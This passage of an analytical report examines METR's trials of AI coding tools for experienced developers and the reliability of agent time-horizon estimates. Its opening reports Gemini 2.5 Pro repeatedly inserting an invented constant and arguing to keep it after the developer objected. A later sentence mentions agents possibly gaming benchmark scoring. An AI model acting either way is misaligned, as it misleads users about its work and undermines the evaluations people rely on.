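In another case, Denicola wanted support for a newer type of rule in CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. Browsers assign numbered constants to older types of CSS rule but not to newer ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro kept adding a constant anyway, with an invented value of 16, and generated arguments for keeping it when he objected. His expertise let him spot the mistake immediately, which shortened his review but did not give him working code.

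On tasks without AI, Denicola just sat down and coded. He knew the code, he had chosen tasks he expected to be small, and the screen recording kept him from getting distracted. A developer who concentrates less on an ordinary day might take longer without AI, which would leave more time for AI to save. Denicola could also have written standing instructions for the agent, but he judged that this wasn't worth the effort for nine tasks. Someone who used agents every day could reuse such instructions on hundreds of tasks.

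### Objections

The most common objection is that the developers did not know the tools well enough. Only 44% had used Cursor before the trial. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, thought the result mainly showed a steep learning curve, with developers working more slowly while they learned.

The paper's checks give limited support to the idea that inexperience with Cursor caused the slowdown. Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as those who had not. Leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI hardly changed the result, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours of use. Nate Rush, one of the paper's two lead authors, wrote in a reply published by Willison that some earlier studies had found AI saved time for developers who had no more experience with their tools than those in this trial. Denicola, who had hardly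 used agents before, also doubts that inexperience was a major cause, because he found Cursor's agent easy to learn.

Much longer experience may still matter. The one developer with more than 50 hours in Cursor seemed to work roughly 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told the researchers of more than 100 hours of Cursor use before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down, and including those tasks in the over-50-hours group brings the group's average effect to about zero. Two people are far too few to show what hundreds of hours of practice would do. Rush also noted that the effect of practice is hard to test, because developers who rely on AI for long enough may become worse at working without it, and AI would then appear to save more time even if it had not become more useful.

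The trial may have encouraged developers to use AI when they normally wouldn't have, and several participants said this sometimes happened. The paper is not quite consistent about how much it mattered. The text reports no clear effect, but according to a figure caption, developers who were experimenting with AI or using it as much as possible slowed down more than those who used it normally. Overuse may therefore account for part of the 19% slowdown.

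The tasks were also shorter than usual. One developer described them as normal work "sampled from the small end". Small, clearly defined tasks are easier for both AI and experts, so Becker and colleagues could not say in which direction this shifted the result. By the delegation formula, short tasks also leave AI less time to save. But they are still part of a maintainer's work, and many of the tasks a developer immediately knows how to do are short.

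The slowdown could also reflect larger scope, since developers might do more within the same task when they can use AI. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI, but that difference could have arisen by chance, and more code is not necessarily more useful work. Developers who thought their AI tasks had grown in scope were slowed down less than the others, when they should have been slowed down more if larger scope explained the result.

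Other objections concern the measurements. Developers reported their own times, some used different editors in the two conditions, and a few never finished all their tasks. For 27 tasks, nobody had reviewed the change by the end of the trial, so the researchers had to estimate the time spent after review. They repeated the analysis to see how much each of these problems affected the result.

| Change to the analysis | Extra time with AI |
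|---|---|
| None (main estimate) | 19% |
| Leave out 25 early tasks that used a different method of randomising | 20% |
| Include only developers with comparable editors in both conditions | 24% |
| Include only developers who finished every assigned task | 21% |
| Use the length of screen recordings instead of reported times | 25% |
| Make extreme assumptions about time after review for the 27 tasks | 14% to 23% |

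The reported times seem reliable, since they give a slowdown of 24% on the tasks with recordings, almost the same as the recordings do. None of these changes turns the slowdown into a speedup. However, in a related check limited to developers who finished all the tasks assigned to them without AI, the slowdown was 42%. Estimates can evidently change a lot when a few developers drop out of the sample, which is another reason for caution about the split by task exposure.

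The 19% slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools, and no further check on the data can turn it into an estimate for the agents of December 2026. Developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, with models whose output was acceptable less than half the time. Becker and colleagues expected that more reliable or faster systems might speed up the same developers on the same projects.

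Finally, developers who depended heavily on AI may have declined to take part, because they would have had to do about half of their tasks without it. Nobody gave this reason while METR was recruiting, but one participant said afterwards they would be unlikely to join another such trial for this reason. By the time of the follow-up, selection effects were severe enough that METR could no longer tell how large the true speedup was.

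## Other randomised trials, before and since

Before METR's 2025 trial, several randomised trials had found that AI saved programmers time or raised their output. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), freelancers wrote a small web server. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), Google engineers made a change to code that was new to them. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed experiments in which three companies gave an AI tool to some of their developers for everyday work.

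| Trial | When | Participants | AI tools | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | May–June 2022 | 95 freelancers | Autocomplete | 56% less time |
| Cui and colleagues | 2022–2023 | 4,867 company developers | Autocomplete | 26% more completed tasks |
| Paradis and colleagues | Summer 2024 | 96 Google engineers | Autocomplete, automatic adjustment of pasted code, code from written instructions | About 21% less time |

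None of these tools was an agent, so the size of the gains is mostly of historical interest. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) describes every earlier study of this kind as a study of completion or chat tools. That description fits these three studies, but it doesn't fully fit METR's 2025 trial, where developers also used an agent.

The percentages also measure different things. Peng and colleagues timed people until their code passed a set of tests, Paradis and colleagues added up time spent in the editor and related tools, and Cui and colleagues counted finished pull requests. If working hours and task size stay the same, 26% more output means about 21% less time per task. Such varied measures are typical of research on AI coding assistants, where Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 different measures of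 productivity and related outcomes, while a single study typically uses five.

The trials are more useful for what they found about experience, though each of them defines it differently.

### Years, hours and tenure

Peng and colleagues tested the autocomplete tool GitHub Copilot just before it became generally available. They hired freelancers through the platform Upwork and paid them by speed, from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking longer than two and a half hours. The freelancers had to write a program that read the text of a web request and returned the right response, and they were timed until it passed twelve automatic tests. In each group, 35 people finished, taking 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without it. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in time runs from 21% to 89%.

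Everyone started from a new template, so nobody could know the codebase in advance. Many participants may not have known the task well either. It was described in the job advert as routine and expected to take about an hour at most, but people without Copilot took more than two and a half times as long. Copilot would probably not have saved 90 minutes for a developer who already had the solution in mind.

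Less experienced programmers seemed to benefit more. The researchers estimated that each additional year of professional programming reduced the time saved by about eight minutes. If experience made no difference, chance would produce a pattern at least that strong about 6% of the time. But experienced programmers may have needed less time to begin with, so experience could reduce the saving in minutes without reducing it as a percentage. For example, if Copilot cut everyone's time by 56%, someone who needed 200 minutes would save 112, and someone who needed 60 would save 34.

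Time spent programming each day had the opposite association: each additional hour was associated with an estimated saving about 12 minutes larger. The analysis looked at eight characteristics of about 70 people, so some of these patterns may be due to chance.

Participants in this trial underestimated the benefit of AI, whereas those in METR's 2025 trial overestimated it. Freelancers who had used Copilot put their productivity gain at 35% on average. The control group, who had only watched a one-minute video about the tool, gave the same figure when asked to imagine the gain. Perhaps both groups were mostly reporting their general impression of AI.

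Paradis and colleagues set a task closer to professional work. Their participants had worked at Google for at least a year and were proficient in C++. Starting from an unfinished change of ten files and 474 lines, they had to add a service that recorded messages from a fictional product. They had to write new code, update the tests and build files, and get all the tests to pass. They worked in their usual editor but did not know the code, and their familiarity with this kind of task varied. AI could therefore save them some of the time they would have spent learning the code, whereas a maintainer working on her own project would need little of that time.

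Senior engineers finished faster than junior ones, but they might have been equally far ahead without AI. Whether AI helped them more depends on how much time it saved each group. Paradis and colleagues had predicted larger savings for senior engineers, for people who spend more of the day coding and for frequent users of AI tools. Their summary of the findings reports such a pattern only for hours of coding, where the difference was large but not statistically significant. That difference is in the same direction as the result for the freelancers. People who code all day may judge suggestions more quickly, which would reduce the time they spend on review.

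Cui and colleagues come closest to measuring knowledge of a codebase, because they could compare developers by how long they had worked at their company. They studied developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. According to InfoQ (2024), Microsoft and Accenture randomly chose which developers received Copilot, while the third company gave it to everyone but randomised the starting dates. The 26% increase has a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 6% to 46%.

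Recent hires gained far more than established staff. DX's *Copilot’s impact on productivity* reports increases of 27% to 39% for developers with short tenure and 8% to 13% for those with long tenure, depending on whether the measure is pull requests, commits or builds (runs that turn source code into a working program). The increases were 21% to 40% for junior developers and 7% to 16% for senior ones. Cui and colleagues found a statistically significant rise in completed tasks only among more recent hires and more junior developers, according to a passage quoted by jsr6720 in *MSFT Accenture and F100 SWE walk into a bar*.

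Long-tenure developers were also 4.3% less likely to accept Copilot's suggestions, but a difference that small can hardly explain the gap in output. They may instead have had less to gain from suggestions about code they already knew, which would fit the larger slowdown on familiar types of task in METR's 2025 trial.

Differences in the work could produce the same gap, however. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that these companies allocated work according to skill and tenure. Suppose coding takes half of a junior developer's time on each pull request but only a quarter of a senior developer's, and design, review and meetings take the rest. If AI cuts coding time by 40% for both, the junior developer's output rises by 25% and the senior developer's by 11%. Both figures fall within the ranges DX gives, even though AI helps the two equally with coding.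 The tenure result therefore fits the idea that AI saves less time on familiar work, but doesn't establish it.

### METR's second trial

METR started another trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). In the trial, 57 developers with a median of ten years' experience worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. Ten of them had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller, newer and less mature ones. As in the first trial, developers described each task before learning whether they could use AI for it, then recorded how long it took.

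METR (2026) estimated the effect separately for returning and new developers.

| Group | Change in completion time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, all 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the new estimates are savings, but both intervals include zero. The estimated saving is larger for the returning developers than for the new recruits, but the intervals are too wide to conclude that AI helped the returning developers more. If AI affected both groups equally, chance would still produce a gap this large about a third of the time. A greater benefit for the returning developers would also be odd, since the new recruits worked on smaller and younger projects, where one might expect AI to do better.

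The change from +19% to −18% is harder to attribute to chance. A difference that large would occur only about 2% of the time if nothing had changed, according to a rough calculation that treats the two estimates as independent. But much had changed besides the tools, including the tasks and the pay. The +19% also covers all 16 original developers, while the −18% covers only the ten who returned, who may have differed from the other six.

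Two trials of the same tools could also give quite different results. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, the reanalysis based on medical and economic trials, estimates that repeats of the first trial could show anything from a 55% decrease in time to a 193% increase, even without any progress in AI. The second trial is probably a closer repeat than that range assumes, because ten developers took part in both. Still, some of the difference between the trials may not come from improvement in the agents.

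METR thinks AI probably saved developers more time in early 2026 than in early 2025. But it bases this on conversations with participants, and calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

### Missing developers and missing tasks

METR worried most about who declined to take part. Participants had to do about half their tasks without AI, and more and more developers were unwilling to do that. Even one developer from the first trial felt torn when invited back, because "I really like using AI!" People who refuse for this reason presumably expect AI to save them a lot of time. If they are right, the trial is missing some of the developers who gain most, and its average understates the saving.

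Their expectations could be wrong, since the developers in the first trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. But those developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks AI would help with more. That gives some reason to worry about the tasks that people who did take part held back.

Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided issues that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours by hand, because being assigned to do them without AI would be too painful. Randomisation can't correct for this, because it only divides up the tasks that developers submit.

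Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI would save three minutes on each of seven tasks and 40 minutes on each of the other three, reducing her total time by about 24%. If she keeps those three tasks out of the trial, it will measure a reduction of only 5%, even if its measurements are perfect.

The true distortion may be smaller than in this example. The 30% to 50% figure is the share of developers who held back at least some tasks, not the share of tasks they held back. METR believes that most developers and most tasks were unaffected, but it expects the problem to grow as agents improve.

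The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made both problems worse, because it gave people less reason to accept working without AI. METR suspects that rising expectations of AI mattered more. Lower pay may also have deterred people with well-paid work elsewhere, regardless of how much AI helped them, and it is unclear which way that would move the estimate.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they could not use AI for them, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers gave up on tasks that were turning out to be slow, the no-AI tasks they finished would be unusually quick, which could make AI look less useful than it is. Adjusting for the developers' forecasts would help only if they had foreseen which tasks would be slow.

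### Hours that are hard to count

Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble reporting their time. If a developer supervises three agents on three tasks for an hour and records an hour for each task, the data will show three hours of work instead of one, and AI will look much slower than it was. If she instead divides the hour between the tasks but forgets the minutes she later spent checking on one of the agents, AI will look faster than it was. METR does not say which error was more common.

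The time saved also understates the benefit of AI if developers wrote more tests and documentation when they had it, and overstates the benefit if they accepted worse code.

Some developers told METR that they had started choosing tasks that suited agents. METR took this up in *Task Substitution and Uplift* (May 2026), which distinguishes the effect of AI on the tasks people did before, its effect on the tasks they do now, and its effect on the value of their work. These can differ widely. For example, AI might shorten a developer's usual bug fix from 30 minutes to 25, making her 1.2 times as fast. It might also let her build a set of charts in half an hour that would have taken five hours by hand, making her 10 times as fast on a task she would otherwise never have done. But if the charts are worth only an hour of her time, she has produced an hour's worth of value in half an hour, a gain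 of 2 times.

For familiar tasks, the relevant effect is usually the effect on the work developers did before they used agents. A trial will overstate that effect if its developers have moved towards tasks that suit agents.

Loss of practice, which Rush warned about after the first trial, may also bias results in favour of AI. *Cyborg evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that most software engineers now depend so heavily on language models that, without them, they would be significantly slower than engineers were before such models existed. One participant in METR's trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

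Whether that counts as a bias depends on the question. A developer's present speed without AI is the right comparison if she is deciding today whether to hand a bug fix to an agent, even if she has become slower. But it would mislead someone asking whether agents have overtaken skilled developers, because part of the agents' apparent progress would come from the developers getting worse.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI helped these developers. The refusals and withheld tasks make that reading more plausible. But a change in the kinds of tasks and a loss of practice would both make the estimates too high, and nobody has measured the size of any of these effects. It seems reasonable to believe that late-2025 AI saved these developers some time, but 18% and 4% are not reliable estimates of how much.

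### Familiar tasks in the second trial

The published results do not compare tasks by prior exposure, which was the most relevant comparison in the first trial. An outside reanalysis of the data METR released compared tasks by how much time developers had predicted, before random assignment, that AI would save. It estimated an overall time saving of 6%, with 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest.

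The difference is in the expected direction, but it is weak evidence. The reanalysis gives no confidence intervals, and its author chose the one-hour threshold after some experimentation, preferring one that showed a larger difference. The split is also a poor proxy for familiarity. AI can't save an hour on a task that takes 40 minutes by hand, so every short task falls into the 5% group, whether or not the developer knew how to do it. That group also includes long tasks on which the developer expected little help from AI.

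The same reanalysis estimated the time saving for individual developers, and the largest was 25%. To allow for the missing data, it then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were absent and that their savings were about as large as the largest in the sample. This raised the overall saving to 20%. That figure depends on the assumptions, and half is probably too high for tasks, since many developers held back none.

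The missing tasks may matter less for familiar work than for developers' work as a whole. A developer who can fix a bug by hand in ten minutes has little reason to withhold it from the trial, because she would lose almost no time by working without AI. She is much more likely to withhold an issue that would take 20 hours by hand. If so, quick familiar tasks are overrepresented in the trial, and this selection would distort an estimate for them less, if METR published one.

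That reasoning does not extend to every familiar task. In the first trial, Denicola spent more than four hours writing similar tests for jsdom, and he knew exactly what they should look like. A developer with a good agent might well refuse to do a job like that by hand. So the trial may be least reliable on familiar work that is long and repetitive, where agents plausibly save the most time.

### Two models on one fixed task

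One way to avoid these refusals is to let everyone use AI but vary which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) reports a pilot of this design. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. Participants all had the same task, making a fine-tuning script run faster, and could each spend eight hours of active work on it. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing AI model, usually for a particular purpose.)

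People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to perform as well as people with Opus 4.6 did in eight, a reported speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, and because METR chose the task, participants could not keep the jobs best suited to AI out of the study.

The 1.8 ratio compares how long people took to reach the same result, not how fast the scripts written with Fable 5 ran. It also depends on how quickly progress slows down. If the people with Opus 4.6 made most of their improvements in the first five hours and only small ones after that, people with a slightly better model could match their final result hours earlier. The speed-up would then look large even though the scripts differed little. A bug fix with a single correct answer has no such period of small improvements to shorten.

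An open-ended search for speed is also quite different from a familiar task. An engineer may know at once which changes are worth trying, but has to run the script to learn how much each one helps. A newer model that proposes better experiments could save that engineer hours of testing without saving much time for a maintainer who already knows which line to change.

Above all, the pilot compares two AI models with each other, so it doesn't show whether developers are faster with either than without AI. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes with the older model and about 33 minutes with the newer one, which is 1.8 times as fast. A developer who would need 90 minutes by hand saves time with either model. One who would need 45 minutes saves time only with the newer model. One who knows exactly what to do and would need 20 minutes is faster without either.

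## Agents working alone against human times and scores

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how agents do on their own. For the best models of late 2026, the 50% horizon is several days of human work. But the people METR times are new to the code, and a bug fix that takes six minutes for a developer who knows the code might take them more than an hour. A horizon of several days therefore doesn't establish that an agent can easily handle that fix.

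### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with a suite of 170 tasks. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to write code for a graphics chip that makes a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

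For most of the tasks that take a minute or more, METR measured human completion times by paying people, called baseliners, to do them. The baseliners were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They worked in the same computer environment as the agents and earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other baseliners. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful completion times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. If one baseliner takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as a two-hour task. METR estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which it had no timed attempts.

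Each agent then attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. The fit gives each agent its own values of h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 0.5, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. A larger β means p falls more steeply as tasks get longer.

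Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. This fivefold gap is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. With these horizons, β is about 0.86, and the curve gives the following predictions.

| Human time for the task | Agent's predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 95% |
| 10 minutes | 89% |
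| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The horizon measures how hard a task the agent can do, not how long the agent works on it. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than the baseliners, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page last updated in May 2026. But a maintainer may be faster than the agent. If a bug takes a baseliner 80 minutes, an agent that is five times as fast needs 16 minutes, so a maintainer who can fix it in 5 minutes still finishes first.

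An agent with a 50% success rate across tasks can still succeed or fail consistently on particular ones. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

This matters when a developer decides which tasks to give an agent. Suppose she has one task of each kind, and each would take her an hour by hand. Instructing the agent, waiting and reviewing take 25 minutes per task. Handing over all three saves her 15 minutes in total, because she loses 25 on the task the agent can't do. She would save 40 minutes if she recognised that task and did it herself. Developers in METR's 2025 trial were fairly good at predicting which tasks AI would help with more, so they could perhaps make some of these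 choices correctly.

For familiar tasks, though, both 50% and 80% are low standards, because the developer would nearly always succeed. Joel Becker, a lead author of that trial, suggested in a 2025 talk that developers might need an agent to be right 95% to 99% of the time before they could accept its work without much checking. According to AI Engineer's write-up of the talk, *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, he offered this as a possible explanation of the slowdown and had not measured it. The agent in the table reaches 95% only on tasks of about four minutes, and 99% only on tasks of about 35 seconds.

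The true figures may be less discouraging. METR (2026) explained in a March note that the fitted curve tends to be too shallow because it depends heavily on how agents do on very easy tasks. Other reasonable curves raised the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100% and lowered their 50% horizons by up to 35%. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because estimating one would require many more short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

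METR also uses a separate set of practice tasks to pick a setup that gets good performance from each model. A developer using an agent with its default settings may get worse results from the same model. Human reviewers check suspicious runs in case the agent has gamed the scoring.

### Contractors and maintainers on the same issues

Becker compares the baseliners to skilled engineers in their first days or week of a job. METR likewise advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or freelance contractor, not for someone who already knows the project.

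Kwa and colleagues describe how a maintainer, unlike a newcomer to the codebase, can guess the cause of a bug from past bugs in the same package, find it quickly because she knows the code, and decide from the organisation's priorities whether a quick patch will do. Having a strong intuition about a task more or less means having this kind of knowledge. METR designed most of its tasks to need little of this knowledge, which makes the comparison between agents and baseliners fairer but leaves out the maintainer's main advantage.

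Even without a large codebase to learn, human baseliners spend a good deal of time getting started. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. So a ten-minute task may include less than three minutes of work on the problem itself.

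Kwa and colleagues tested how much difference knowing the code makes, using five recent issues from one of METR's repositories. One issue contained two jobs, so there were six tasks. The repository's maintainers recorded their time on each task, and contractors from the baseliner pool attempted four of them. Three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) tried each task several times. Maintainers reviewed the results as if they were pull requests. They gave 0 to a solution that needed fundamental rework, 0.25 if it needed minor changes before merging, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws and 1 if they could merge it as it was.

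| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Ratio | Contractor's score | o1's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a plotting step that could not find a file or folder | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1 | 0.875 |
| Reweight runs in a statistical calculation | 20 min | 113 min | 5.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Second half of the double issue | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Add simple comments to ten Python files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 0.75 | 0 |

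Contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The lowest ratio is probably an underestimate, because that contractor's solution still needed changes after 113 minutes. The contractor who did the second half of the double issue worked on a slightly different version of it.

Kwa and colleagues concluded that the models' performance was consistent with the contractors' times but not with the maintainers' times. A rough check is possible for o1, which had a 50% horizon of about 39 minutes. If its 80% horizon was a fifth of that, its predicted average success rate on these four tasks is about 80% using the maintainers' times and about 33% using the contractors' times. Its actual average score was 0.43, much closer to the prediction from the contractors' times, although a score is not quite the same as a success rate.

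The two tasks that contractors finished fastest were also the two that o1 usually got right. With only four tasks, that would happen by chance one time in six, so it is weak evidence that contractors' times track difficulty for o1. But the maintainers' times clearly don't, since three of the four tasks took them five minutes each, and o1 did well on two of those and scored zero on the third.

That third task, adding the comments, was one of the easiest for a maintainer, presumably because she already knew what each file was for. It took a contractor more than an hour and a half, and the three models never completed it in about 30 attempts between them. A developer who immediately sees how to do a task may therefore be wrong to assume it is easy for an agent.

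Contractors and models had different difficulties, however. Contractors often didn't know the project's tools or methods, and one had to ask what DVC (a data-tracking tool) was. The models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the codebase. Agents can now search a repository far better than they could in 2024, so they may no longer resemble contractors as closely. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with newer models.

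#### Reviewing is quicker for maintainers too

The same experiment provides rare figures on how long it takes to review agents' work. Maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes per solution and contractors took 8. Maintainers also agreed with each other much more. The correlations between their scores were 88% to 91%, compared with 50% to 60% for contractors.

In the delegation inequality, knowing the code well lowers both the time to do a task by hand and the time to review someone else's attempt, but here it lowered the time by hand much more. On the four tasks that both groups did, maintainers averaged about 9 minutes by hand and contractors 89. Reviewing took roughly 40% of the time a maintainer would have needed to do the work, but only 9% for a contractor. Even if instructing the agent and waiting for it took no time, delegating would have saved time only if the agent's success rate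 was above roughly 40% for a maintainer or 9% for a contractor.

On a five-minute fix, 3.5 minutes of review would leave 90 seconds for everything else, even if the agent never failed. This slightly understates the time left, because easy issues took less time to review than average. The evidence covers only a handful of issues in one repository, but it suggests that familiarity reduces the benefit of an agent on short tasks, which the delegation formula alone could not establish.

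Becker also points out that handing a task to an agent can slow the developer down on a later task that depends on it. Suppose a developer could do two related tasks by hand in 30 minutes each. An agent takes over the first, and she spends only 10 minutes instructing it and reviewing the result. But the second task, which the agent can't do, requires knowing exactly how the first was done. If the second task now takes her 55 minutes, she has spent 65 minutes in total instead of 60, even though the benchmark would record a success on the first task.

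#### Converting a horizon into a maintainer's hours

If agents' success depends on how long tasks take contractors, METR's horizons should be shorter when measured in the time of someone who knows the code. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. Dividing by the ratios in the table gives 6 to 20 minutes of a maintainer's time. The tasks in METR's 2025 trial took its developers two hours on average, and most of the developers used weaker models than o3. This would be consistent with those models scoring well on benchmarks but not saving the developers time.

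The ratios probably shrink on longer tasks, though. Suppose a contractor needs 75 minutes to learn how a project works and is then as fast as the maintainer. A 5-minute fix would take the contractor 80 minutes, or 16 times as long, and a 20-minute fix would take 95 minutes, or nearly 5 times as long. Both ratios are close to what Kwa and colleagues measured. But an eight-hour job would take nine and a quarter hours, only about 1.2 times as long. Under this assumption, o3's 110 minutes would correspond to 35 minutes for a maintainer.

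Longer jobs usually involve more of the codebase, so a contractor would have more to learn, and the true ratio is probably between these extremes. The conversion also applies only to work in a real project. Nobody has a maintainer's knowledge of METR's self-contained tasks, so a 110-minute task might take anyone with the right skills about 110 minutes.

In the original study, Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to the human baseliners, whose 50% horizon was only about an hour and a half, shorter than o3's. They consider this figure artificially low because the bonuses encouraged baseliners to guess quickly or give up early and move on to another task, and because some lacked the expertise a task required. The result is therefore weak evidence that agents overtook people long ago. A maintainer who is fixing her own project seldom has either problem.

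### The estimates in November 2026

Horizons have grown quickly. The figures below come from different versions of METR's task suite, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little.

| Model | Date | Approximate horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | late 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
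| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | a working week |

The last row comes from press accounts of METR's latest capability update. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. Its full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing an article in The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length grows about tenfold in a year. Kwa and colleagues originally found a doubling time of about seven months for the years since 2019.

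Dividing a 40-hour working week by the ratios from METR's own repository gives between two and seven hours of a maintainer's time. If contractors instead lose a fixed 75 minutes, the estimate is almost 39 hours. The range is wide, but even its lower end is well above six minutes. So a late-2026 agent should be able to complete most short, clearly described fixes, including ones that would take a newcomer an hour or two. For these tasks, the time it takes to describe the job and check the result now matters more than whether the agent can do it.

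With agents' time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a ratio of 5.5 amounts to a delay of about nine months, and a ratio of 18.6 to about 15 months. The best agents' horizon reached tasks that take a newcomer five hours in late 2025. If the ratios hold for longer tasks, it would reach tasks that take a maintainer five hours sometime between late summer 2026 and early 2027.

#### Why the latest figures are so uncertain

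To find the point where an agent's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails, and it is running out of them. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. A few weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 was close to the limit of what the new suite could measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for the model, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, advises against taking the number literally. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

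METR has since added much longer tasks, but timing people on them takes many hours. The original study used 2,529 hours of human work, which would cover only about 63 attempts at 40-hour tasks. Many of those attempts would fail, since the people timed on the first suite often succeeded less than half the time on its longer tasks. Cotra notes that human times are more often guesses for long tasks than for shorter ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the new tasks as "estimated to take humans far longer", which suggests that nobody has timed people on all of them.

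Human times are uncertain even where METR measured them. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, accounted for the small number of attempts per task and for tasks that no baseliner completed, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would have a much larger effect, multiplying or dividing every horizon by 2.3.

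METR ignores failed human attempts when it estimates how long a task takes, which can make tasks look easier than they are. If one baseliner finishes in two hours and three give up after five, the task counts as a two-hour task. When ErnestScribbler took failures into account, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Measuring in maintainers' hours has the opposite effect, making agents look worse.

The growth trend is more robust than the individual horizons, since each of ErnestScribbler's variations changed the doubling time by less than 10%. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor and the trend is unaffected. The trend would change if the error depended on task length, for example because METR used stronger baseliners for harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test that possibility.

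Some evidence suggests that such an error matters. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, where the human times are estimates for an engineer who has spent a few hours learning the codebase. Horizons measured this way doubled about every 70 days, while the comparable figure on METR's own tasks was 143 days. Kwa and colleagues think the estimates may be too low, particularly for the easiest tasks, because contractors took much longer on those than estimated. The same pattern would appear if newcomers lost a roughly fixed amount of time on every task. In that case, agents' horizons would start lower but grow faster when measured in the time of people who know the code.

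For short tasks, human time may be a poor guide to whether an agent will succeed. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 minutes, and then rises. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The time people spend reading instructions may partly explain this, since it can make a trivial task look like a ten-minute one.

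#### Tasks that a program cannot score

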